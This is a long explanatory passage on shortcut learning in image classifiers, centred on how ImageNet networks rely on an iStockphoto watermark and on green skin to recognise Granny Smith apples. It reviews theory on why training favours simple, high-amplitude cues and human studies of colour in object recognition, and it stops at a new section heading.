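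The method also found cues in two fish classes. Altering a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but altering it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training pictures of white sharks show the bars of the cages that protect divers. Counterfactuals for "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up to the camera, sometimes included fingers or faces. In all three classes, the training pictures contain what appeared, so the lettering is less likely to be a chance product of the search.

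### Stamping the watermark on test pictures

A counterfactual comes from a search that can paint anything to raise a network's score, so it doesn't show what a real watermark would do. To test that, Boreiko and colleagues added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures of all classes and classified them again. On the bell pepper, the mark alone changed the prediction to Granny Smith, with a share of 65%.

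They measured precision and recall for the Granny Smith class on the robust network and two ordinary ones: a standard ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B7 trained with Noisy Student, a method that uses a large pool of extra pictures. Precision is the fraction of pictures classified as Granny Smith that show one, and recall is the fraction of Granny Smith pictures that the network classifies as such.

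| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision | Recall | Apples recognised, of 30 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 22 → 21 | 14 → 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 28 → 25 | 3 → 22 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 28 → 28 | 3 → 13 |

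The last two columns are a reconstruction, since the paper gives only percentages. Boreiko and colleagues set aside 20,000 test pictures to calibrate the networks' confidence. If these came from the 50,000 labelled validation pictures, about 30 per class remained. The published figures fit a class of exactly 30 apples, the only size up to 50 that gives recalls of both 93.3% and 83.3%. With 30 apples, every precision figure also corresponds to whole numbers of pictures. For ResNet-50, for example, 28 of 31 is 90.3% and 25 of 47 is 53.2%.

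The fall in precision from 90% to 53% comes from 19 extra false positives among nearly 30,000 pictures of other things, or about one picture in 1,600. Precision fell so far because the class is tiny, so a handful of wrong pictures can outnumber the right ones. The watermark probably changes the prediction for pictures that the classifier already found close to a Granny Smith, perhaps including bell peppers, but Boreiko and colleagues do not report which pictures changed.

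Any clumsy overlay might have produced some of the 19 new false positives, because the watermark also lowered accuracy in general and every picture that a network gets wrong is a false positive for some class. If the accuracy figures come from the same 30,000 pictures, ResNet-50 made about 4,100 additional errors, an average of 4 per class, compared with 19 for Granny Smith. EfficientNet-B7 made about 750, an average of less than one per class, compared with 10 for Granny Smith. The class therefore gained about five times the average in ResNet-50 and about thirteen times in EfficientNet-B7. This supports the claim of a specific link between the watermark and the class, although new errors never spread evenly. Boreiko and colleagues note that the lines in the watermark resemble features of classes such as bow, safety pin and reel, and those may have gained even more.

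Boreiko and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in false positives while false negatives stay the same, which matches the paper's figures for EfficientNet-B7 but not for ResNet-50. The recall of ResNet-50 fell by ten percentage points, which in the reconstruction means that it missed five of the 30 apples instead of two, even though all 30 now carried the mark that is supposed to point to their class. On the three additional apples it missed, the mark evidently disturbed recognition more than it helped.

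The test also lacks a control with a different overlay, such as another agency's mark or scrambled letters in the same typeface. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) partly filled this gap in *Mark My Words*. They stamped random seven-character strings on 998 ImageNet pictures and measured, for 20 networks, how well each class's score separated the stamped copies from the originals. With Latin letters, the scores that did this best belonged to classes naturally linked to text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". (Chinese characters affected classes with no such link, including the known case, "carton".) Granny Smith was not among the top five classes in the Latin test, where it should have stood out if lettering in general raised its score. The networks have therefore more likely learned something particular to the iStockphoto mark, though text in general may still have a weaker effect.

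### Two networks without the lettering

The search for counterfactuals worked only on robust networks, which few people use. Within the year, most of the same group removed this restriction in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022). Their method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They add noise to the original photograph up to the halfway point of the process, then have the model remove it. At each step, they adjust the picture to move it towards the target class and keep it close to the original.

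The nudge towards the target class normally follows the classifier's gradient, the direction of change that raises the class's probability fastest. For an ordinary classifier, this direction is mostly noise, and following it hardly changes the picture. Augustin and colleagues instead use the gradient of a robust network, rotated where necessary to lie within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. Following this new direction produces visible features. It also still raises the probability the ordinary classifier gives the class, because small steps in any direction less than 90 degrees from that classifier's gradient do so.

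When the target was Granny Smith, the new method again produced lettering for the robust ResNet-50, but not for two ordinary networks, Swin-TF and ConvNeXt. The latter two had been trained on ImageNet-22k, the full collection, before their final training on the 1,000 classes. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this might have weakened the shortcut, but say a more detailed analysis would be needed to be sure.

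The EfficientNet seems to contradict this. It also had extra data, from JFT-300M, a private Google collection of some 300 million pictures, yet the watermark still cut its precision to 68.3%. It was trained with Noisy Student, in which a first network learns from ImageNet and then labels the extra pictures, and a second network learns from both sets. The second network therefore trains on the 53 marked apples directly, and may also learn the first network's mistakes from the labels. Boreiko and colleagues took the drop in precision as a sign that JFT-300M contains the same artifact, but it could have happened even if JFT-300M had no watermarked Granny Smiths.

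The two results may not conflict, because they come from different tests. Boreiko and colleagues stamped a mark on pictures and counted errors, while Augustin and colleagues looked for lettering in a few generated pictures. If a search can reach a high Granny Smith probability by painting green skin, it may not add letters, even if letters would also have worked. Nobody appears to have stamped the mark on pictures for Swin-TF and ConvNeXt, or to have checked the EfficientNet's Granny Smith counterfactuals for text, though either test would be easy.

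Both kinds of extra data also seem to help on a broader benchmark. For each of 100 classes, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected 75 real pictures that show a spurious feature of the class without the class object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. A network scores 1 if it always gives the class a higher probability on pictures of the real object than on these. ConvNeXt-B scored 0.802 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone and 0.892 when first trained on the larger collection. EfficientNet-B7 scored between 0.826 and 0.834 without Noisy Student and 0.907 with it.

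A model can score high and still rely considerably on a shortcut. A larger ConvNeXt scored 0.93 on "quill", yet it classified over 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as quills. So Swin-TF and ConvNeXt more likely have a weaker form of the shortcut than none at all.

### A rare cue and a near-universal one

The watermark identifies the seller of the photograph and appears on about 4% of the training pictures. It is not part of the apple, so it is plainly an artifact. It is less clear that the green is an artifact, because green skin is part of the fruit and apparently appears in nearly all of the pictures.

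Removing the green made SqueezeNet miss apples, whereas adding the watermark to pictures of other things can make ResNet-50 label them Granny Smiths. Removing the watermark could do little damage, because 96% of the apples never had it. Someone who ran ResNet-50 on a folder of iStockphoto previews would get an unusual number of false Granny Smiths. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the problem, because at the training rate only about two of the 50 validation apples would carry the watermark.

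Only one in 25 pictures of the class has the watermark, but networks can learn a cue from far fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class, in three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 small pictures. They then counted how many test pictures the network gave a clearly higher probability of belonging to that class when the pattern was added. With a strong pattern of random noise covering the whole picture, one to three marked training pictures were enough to raise that number significantly. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect.

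A watermark is more like the small patterns than the noise. Artificial patterns may be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with natural settings. They removed every training picture with a given setting, such as autumn, and put back only a few from a single class. In five of nine trials, putting back ten pictures, by their count under 0.02% of the training data, significantly increased the number of other objects in that setting that the network assigned to the class. The 53 watermarked apple pictures are a smaller share of ImageNet, about 0.004%, but there are about five times as many of them, and the watermark looks much the same in each.

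A more common watermark served as a shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, an older collection. According to *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), between 15% and 20% of its horse pictures had watermarks that classifiers used to recognise horses.

How often a cue appears within a class matters, but so does how often a picture with the cue belongs to that class. Suppose that 200 pictures in the other 999 classes also carry the iStockphoto mark (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have published the real one). Then 53 of the 253 marked training pictures, or 21%, would be Granny Smiths, compared with 0.1% of all training pictures. By contrast, nearly every Granny Smith is green, but so are cucumbers, tree frogs and many bell peppers.

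## Why training settles on colour

The apple's outline, stem and speckles go with the Granny Smith label about as reliably as its green skin does, so how often green appears in the class cannot fully explain why a network uses it. Something in training must favour one cue over others that would also work. Researchers have studied this mostly on artificial data, where they can make two cues equally reliable and see which one a network uses.

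### Two cues that always agree

The effect already appears in a model small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each picture is just two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, and the label y is +1 for "apple" and −1 for "not apple". Colour is 3 for apples and −3 for everything else. Shape is 1 for apples and −1 for everything else. Either number is enough to get every label right, but colour has three times the amplitude. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

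output = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape

Training minimises the squared loss, (output − y)². For an apple the output is 3w₁ + w₂, and for anything else it is the negative of that, so the loss is zero whenever

3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Here are three of them, with the output each gives for an apple:

| Weights (colour, shape) | Sum of squared weights | Ordinary apple | Colour removed | Colour reversed |
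|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3, 0 | 0.111 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

All three models classify the training pictures and new pictures of the same kind perfectly. Their predictions differ only when someone changes the colour.

Gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at the solution in the last row. Changing w₁ slightly moves the output three times as far as changing w₂ by the same amount, so every step goes in the direction (3, 1). The weights grow in that ratio until 3w₁ + w₂ reaches 1, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. Colour then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output and shape supplies 0.1. Without colour, the output is 0.1, which is barely enough to classify the image as an apple. With the colour reversed, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, a fairly firm "not apple".

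The last row also has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs with zero loss. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) states the general result that gradient descent on least squares converges to the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of that sum) if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives it as a theorem for problems with more weights than examples.

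Because colour has three times the amplitude of shape, its weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight contributes three times as much to the output. Colour therefore contributes nine times as much as shape. In general, if one cue has *a* times the amplitude of the other, it supplies a²/(a² + 1) of the output, which is 80% for a = 2 and 99% for a = 10.

The solution training reaches also depends on the starting point. A model that began at (0, 1), perhaps because an earlier task had taught it shape, would already have zero loss, so gradient descent would leave it there.

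Real networks do not receive colour as a single number, but the number of pixels a feature covers in a photograph is something like its amplitude. In a close-up, an apple's skin fills thousands of pixels with much the same green, while the outline that distinguishes it from a lemon covers only a thin line of pixels.

### Networks with several perfect cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested which cue real networks use by building training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly. They named the design after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of how flexibly people switch between sorting rules.

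Suppose every small object in the training set has label 1, every triangle has label 2 and every blue object has label 3. The training set then can't contain a small blue triangle, so showing one to the trained network tests which feature it uses. The network is using size if it predicts label 1, shape if it predicts label 2 and colour if it predicts label 3.

Scimeca and colleagues added colours to pictures from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. They used four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation) with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Only three of these occur in training. They tested each network on all the combinations and scored it against each cue separately. A network that classifies only by colour scores 100% against colour and 33.3% against each other cue, because each colour appears with its matching shape, for example, in one combination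 out of three.

After training, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, all scored close to 100% against colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer stayed at the 33.3% chance level on the other cues, while ResNet20 made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. Ten runs with different random starting weights gave much the same ranking. The reliance on colour is therefore not specific to convolutional networks.

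When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on scale instead. They could therefore learn another cue, but hardly did so while colour was enough.

In a further test, Scimeca and colleagues first trained ResNet20s to use a single cue by giving them data in which only that cue predicted the label. They then shifted the weights by a random amount and retrained the networks on pictures where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts. Those that had used shape, scale or orientation switched to colour as the shifts grew. This suggests that far more settings of the weights produce a colour rule than a rule based on any other cue.

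The result was less clear-cut on photographs of faces. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these fully accounted for their predictions. Scimeca and colleagues interpret this ranking as a sign that networks use skin colour, although ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features.

### Colour as the simplest cue

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how simple each cue is to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No method can calculate this length in general, so they instead counted the parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn the cue with less than 1% training error.

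| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order is the same as ResNet20's order of use. The link to training comes from an earlier theoretical result about networks with randomly drawn weights. The probability that such a network computes a rule f has a ceiling of roughly

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the rule and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor, so random weights are much likelier to produce a simple rule than a complicated one.

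The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 24 tries. The stand-in is also close to what it is supposed to explain, because a cue that a tiny ResNet can learn is almost by definition one that ResNets learn easily. The ceiling applies to random weights, but a trained network gets its weights from gradient descent. The results aren't entirely consistent either, since shape came ahead of scale in the test with shifted weights. Finally, colour in DSprites is about as simple as it could be, because one pixel of the object is enough to identify it, while the colour of an apple under a yellow kitchen lamp is harder to determine.

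A newer version of the idea makes predictions that can fail. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. For N training pictures, the cost of a rule is

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

where the extra bits pay for the rule's mistakes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 pictures, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

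Marty and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours that mostly match the label. The networks had to tell low digits from high ones. They did use colour when they had few training pictures and digit shape when they had more. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the theory predicts an abrupt switch, and the networks switched gradually. The theory's measure of description length is also based on how many examples a network needs to learn the rule, so "simple" again partly means "easy for this network".

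Under the formula, more data favours shape only if the colour rule makes mistakes that the shape rule doesn't. If both cues predict the label equally well, the totals for the two rules grow at the same rate, and the colour rule's total stays lower for any N. In a class where nearly every apple is green, another thousand photographs of green apples would therefore not make the formula favour shape.

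More data can even strengthen a different shortcut. Marty and colleagues also put a small watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digits did, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use them. Networks relied on digit shape when the training set was medium-sized and switched to the watermarks when it was large. With a bigger bank of patterns, the switch took more training data. By that logic, the repeated mark of a single stock-photo agency should be easy to learn, even if it appears on few apples.

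### Predictivity and availability

Amplitude and simplicity make a cue easier to use but no more reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generate data in which they can set each property on its own. Every example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on yμ_s or yμ_c, and within each class the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of either number is a guess at the label, and predictivity is how often the guess is right:

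ρ = probability that sign(z) = y

A centre of μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85. The network never sees z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factors α_s and α_c are amplitudes, as in the two-cue example, and raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

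Using the shortcut isn't a fault in itself, because it carries some information about the label. The measure of bias therefore compares the network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

Here ŷ is the classifier's decision, coded as 0 or 1, at each of n = 900 test points spread evenly over a grid of z_s and z_c. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

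Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on whichever feature was more available. With enough extra amplitude, it relied too heavily on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature. In one example they plot, the bias was 0.53.

The network's design also affected the bias. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplitude, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear ones.

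Differences in area much smaller than the amplitude ratio of 64 had a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square, and used the colour of each to show the value of one feature, so both cues were colours and differed mainly in size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a ResNet-18 over-relied on it even if it was less predictive.

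They also greyed only the backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Networks then classified more birds correctly on backgrounds associated with the wrong label, so colour had evidently helped make the backgrounds so available. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in pictures of textures. Networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth variations in brightness or colour) although the fine detail predicted the label better. The even green skin of a Granny Smith is also mostly low-frequency.

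### Why the linear models were nearly unbiased

In the linear two-cue model at the start of this section, amplitude alone made colour account for 90% of the output. But Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, and the results differ because the data differ.

In the two-cue example, no picture ever separates colour from shape. The training data cannot determine how to divide the work between them, so amplitude breaks the tie. Now suppose that one picture in 100 has its colour reversed while its shape stays right. Zero loss then requires both

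3w₁ + w₂ = 1 and −3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Only the weights 0 and 1 satisfy both equations, so a linear model that trains for long enough ends up ignoring colour altogether.

Each feature in the generated data is wrong at least 10% of the time, partly on different examples, so there is a single best pair of weights. Tripling a feature's amplitude cuts its best weight to a third and leaves its effect on the output unchanged. In a linear model, amplitude therefore determines which feature the model relies on only when the features are perfectly redundant, but in a deep nonlinear network it can outweigh a real difference in how well the features predict the label.

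Hermann and colleagues also prove theorems about very wide two-layer networks, using "unbiased" in a narrower sense. The proofs assume the data are clustered so tightly that the cues are almost redundant. With amplitudes of 3 and 1 and both centres at 1, the function in the linear theorem has weights of exactly 0.3 and 0.1, as in the two-cue example. This function counts as unbiased because the test is whether rescaling a feature changes the form of the prediction, and in the linear case rescaling only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant.

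For ReLU networks, the corresponding theorem shows a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features, but the effect first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

### Learning speed and the kernel

In the linear model with one reversed picture in 100, colour loses its influence only if training runs long enough. The colour weight first moves quickly towards 0.3 and the other weight towards 0.1. They then drift towards 0 and 1 respectively, about 280 times more slowly.

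Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse such differences in speed with the neural tangent kernel. For any two pictures, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training pictures that training corrects independently of one another. In very wide networks with squared loss, the error that remains in pattern i after time t is proportional to

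e^(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the eigenvalue of the pattern. A pattern with a large eigenvalue is learned sooner. In the example with one reversed picture in 100, the eigenvalues are 9.96 and 0.036, averaged over the pictures, and their ratio is the factor of 280.

Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network and clustered data, directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the large clusters are those where the shortcut agrees with the label, so the network learns the shortcut first.

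They also show that the shortcut keeps an outsized influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and every cluster has the same spread, the size of the final weight on a cluster's direction is

πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the pictures, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 47.5% of the pictures each and two with 2.5% each, all with m = 1. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.32 for the large clusters and 0.024 for the small ones, a ratio of 13. If σ² is 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. The lasting influence thus depends on variation among the pictures within a cluster, which photographs have in abundance.

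Lim and colleagues checked whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, partly on Colored-MNIST. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled −1 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled +1. In training, 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high digits are red, and the rest are blue. In the test set, half the digits in each group are red, so colour doesn't help predict the label. A two-layer ReLU network classified about 92% of the test digits correctly, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST.

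A network that relied only on colour would score 50%, so this one had mostly learned the digits. Colour still lowered its accuracy by about six percentage points. If all its mistakes were on digits in the less usual colour for their class, it got about 16% of those digits wrong. Its test-set predictions were closer to the colour than to the digit only early in training. This reliance on colour is much weaker than the near-total reliance in DSprites, where no training picture contradicted the colour rule.

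*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports the same sequence in a version with a 90% match between colour and label. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. The paper attributes colour's head start to its larger share of the variation in the pixels, 25.43% compared with 16.61% for the digit class.

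These figures understate colour's advantage, because most of the digit class's 16.61% comes from colour. Each class is 90% one colour, so the average pictures of the two classes would differ by 0.8 of the full colour difference even if all the digits had the same shape. That alone would give the digit class 0.8² × 25.43% = 16.3%, which leaves only about 0.3 percentage points for shape.

Li and colleagues also report that networks relied less on colour when trained on small batches of pictures, and more when the pictures contained random noise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features have an early lead over core ones in another simplified model, under a stated condition. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a cue's reliability early in training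 matters, as well as the network's design.

If early training matters this much, pretraining on other data should matter too. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs of dogs and cats in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. The pretrained network was much like the two-cue model that starts at (0, 1), because it had already learned to tell dogs from cats using the many examples in ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet itself from random weights has not already learned to recognise apples.

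### From two classes to a thousand

Colour alone determines the label in the DSprites experiment, but not in ImageNet, where several other classes are also green. A network trained on ImageNet has to combine colour with another feature, such as roundness or a smooth surface, and none of these experiments examines how it does so.

Shape alone does not identify a Granny Smith either, because oranges and pomegranates are also round, and colour helps to tell them apart. Even the best possible classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore use green to some extent. Hermann and colleagues can subtract this legitimate use because they generated their data and know the optimal classifier for it. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for ImageNet, so a failure on grey apples does not show that SqueezeNet relied on green more than the training data justified.

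The availability of green in photographs is also unknown. The skin of an apple varies with lighting, shadow and ripeness, while the toy datasets use a few fixed colours. GoogLeNet lost most of its accuracy on grey fruit and none on grey seats. The theories fit this result, but so does the simpler explanation that colour is more informative about fruit than about seats. Separating the two explanations would require a training set in which the colour of the fruit is no more informative than its shape. ImageNet does not meet this condition because its only apple class is green.

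## Whether green is an artifact or a property of the apple

Granny Smith apples really are green, so one can reasonably argue that SqueezeNet learned nothing wrong by using the colour. The counterargument is that greying a photograph doesn't change which object it shows. A person still sees an apple in the grey picture, so a classifier that labels it "mortar" relies too heavily on colour.

Those who call green an artifact and those who call it a property of the apple both have the facts mostly right. They disagree about what "spurious" means, and they often argue about different claims. Part of the dispute also depends on how people see, which psychologists have tested.

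### How people use colour

Some early experiments found that people recognise objects faster in colour, but others found no difference. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, proposed that whether colour helps depends on whether the object has a diagnostic colour, one typical enough to help identify it.

To find such objects, Tanaka and Presnell gave 30 students 48 object names, with ten seconds per name to list three visual features. The students then named each object's typical colour. Tanaka and Presnell chose the 12 objects whose colour was most often listed first, provided that at least 80% of students agreed on the typical colour. This ruled out "chair". Although 90% gave brown as its typical colour, nobody listed brown first, presumably because tables are brown too.

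Lime easily qualified as colour-diagnostic, since everyone called it green and 87% listed its colour first. Apple did not qualify, since 53% listed its colour first, and 97% considered red its typical colour. Green is therefore diagnostic of the Granny Smith but not of apples in general.

In the most careful of the later experiments, 30 students read a name and then confirmed or denied that a picture matched it. Tanaka and Presnell compared diagnostic objects with non-diagnostic ones that people recognised about equally fast in grey, so that a difference in how distinctive the shapes were would not distort the result. They also added apple to the diagnostic set, in place of lime, which people had been slow to recognise. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

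| Objects | Normal colour | Grey | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic colour | 612 | 667 | 718 |
| No diagnostic colour | 630 | 635 | 662 |
| Apple alone | 522 | 627 | 650 |

The differences in the second row were not statistically reliable. Over both groups of objects, students made errors on 2% of the normally coloured pictures, 3% of the grey ones and 5% of the wrongly coloured ones. Losing a diagnostic colour thus cost them about a twentieth of a second and very few correct answers. (The task was easy, since the students had just read the name. SqueezeNet had to pick one class out of 1,000.)

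Later authors, including Singh and colleagues, summarise the finding as colour helping more with natural objects than with man-made ones. This only roughly matches what Tanaka and Presnell tested, because their diagnostic set included a taxi, a fire engine, a stop sign and a brick, and their non-diagnostic set included a dog, a fish and a bird. The summary does fit their naming experiment, in which 36 students named pictures aloud. The students named six of the diagnostic objects faster in colour, all of them fruit or vegetables, and lemon gained the most, at 171 milliseconds. They named the four manufactured objects slightly more slowly in colour. But in the experiment in the table, colour sped up recognition of the taxi by 231 milliseconds and the fire engine by 137.

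A larger body of evidence also favours diagnosticity over the natural/man-made split. *The role of color in object recognition* (2011), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, measures the benefit of colour by d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It finds a d of 0.28 overall, 0.43 for objects with a diagnostic colour and 0.18 for those without. *The Contribution of Color to Object Recognition* (2012), a later review by the same group, Bramão, Faísca and colleagues, gives 0.45 for natural objects and 0.36 for man-made ones, a much smaller gap.

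Even diagnosticity doesn't always predict the benefit. Bramão and colleagues describe a study of 260 coloured drawings in which the correlation between the two was only 0.05. One possible reason for such conflicts is that experimenters choose their objects by intuition. Keha, Henik and Kalanthroff (2026), in *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, collected 143 words that earlier studies had used for their colour associations and asked 298 people in Britain for the colour of each. Agreement ranged from 36% to 100%.

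People therefore use the green too, but they are less likely than networks to fail without it, at least when they only have to decide whether something is an apple. Naming the variety is harder. Tanaka and Presnell mention frogs and toads as having shapes so alike that green would distinguish them, and much the same is true of a Granny Smith and another apple. Participants in the human experiments were asked only for "apple", so the results don't show how well people would identify a Granny Smith in grey.

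### What counts as spurious

Green is a core feature under Singla and Feizi's definition in *Salient ImageNet*, because almost any description of a Granny Smith includes green skin. In psychology, *The use of conceptual components in language production* similarly suggests that colour may be a core feature of concepts such as "banana" and a more peripheral one of concepts such as "car".

Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers whether a highlighted region lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background. Green skin lies on the main object, so it would not be classed as an artifact. Neither would anything else on the apple, including a shop's sticker if workers took it for part of the fruit. The workers' answers show where a cue is, but not how heavily a network should rely on it. Singla and Feizi also warn that their approach may miss signals with no particular place in the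 picture, and an overall green tint could be one.

They had first counted a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the label. They dropped this criterion because workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The criterion has the same problem with green. Among ImageNet's classes, a grey apple still belongs under "Granny Smith", so green would be spurious. If the classes were apple varieties, removing the green would leave the label undecided.

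The formal definition in their appendix, which follows earlier work by Khani and Liang, makes this dependence on the list explicit. A feature S is spurious if it tells you nothing more about the label L once you know the core features C:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

Let C be everything that identifies the object as an apple, and S the green. If Granny Smith is the only apple class, the probability of that label given C is already 1, so adding S changes nothing and green is spurious. Adding Red Delicious as a class with the same number of pictures lowers the probability given C alone to 0.5, while the probability given both C and S stays near 1 for a green apple. Green is then no longer spurious, although the apple is the same. (In real photographs, blur or a hand may hide much of C, and green then adds information even with ImageNet's classes.) The definition also requires someone to decide beforehand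 what belongs in C, and including green there makes it core by assumption.

Neuhaus and colleagues define the terms by what the classifier does. A feature is *correlated* with a class if it occurs both with and without the class object. It becomes *spurious* when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and *harmful* when it is enough to make the classifier predict the class in a picture without the class object. Green occurs on both Granny Smiths and cucumbers, so it is correlated with the Granny Smith class, and it would become spurious if a classifier used it to identify that class.

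But taken literally, that would make nearly every property of an apple spurious, because pears have stems and oranges are round. Neuhaus and colleagues probably don't intend this. When they labelled features by hand, they marked one as spurious only if its visualisation mainly showed an object other than the class object, so green skin would not count. They concede that a proper definition "is difficult". Their notion of harm is more useful here, because it can be tested without first deciding which properties belong to an apple.

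Abid and colleagues, who documented the case, classify it under "low-level image characteristics" rather than spurious correlations. They list greenness with blurriness as a quality of the image.

### Three claims about the green

Calling the reliance on green a fault can mean that green doesn't really predict the class, that the classifier gives it more weight than its reliability justifies, or that the classifier fails without green.

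Green surely predicts the Granny Smith class, although most green things are not Granny Smiths. A person could check how well it does so by counting pictures. The dataset may exaggerate the link, because web searches favour whole, well-lit fruit over peeled slices and black-and-white prints, and the organisers' class list leaves out every other apple. Some of the near-perfect constancy of the green in the pictures is an artifact, although the colour itself is a property of the fruit.

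It is tempting to infer the second claim from the third, but a classifier can weigh green correctly and still fail on grey pictures. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 98% of Granny Smith pictures show a green object, compared with 10% of pictures in the classes that look most similar. Seeing green then multiplies the odds of "Granny Smith" by 0.98 / 0.10 = 9.8. Seeing any other colour multiplies them by 0.02 / 0.90, or about 1/45. If the shape alone gives odds of 20 to 1, and shape and colour are independent within each class, the results are:

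| Picture | Factor for colour | Odds | Probability of "Granny Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green apple | 9.8 | 196 to 1 | 99.5% |
| Grey photograph, colour treated as unknown | 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Grey photograph, treated as "not green" | 1/45 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |

The classifier in the last row gives green exactly the weight that the colour photographs justify, but it still fails to recognise the grey apple. It treats missing colour as the wrong colour, and training on pictures that are nearly all in colour does little to correct this. SqueezeNet may have failed in the same way, without giving green too much weight.

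### Grey apples, green objects and red apples

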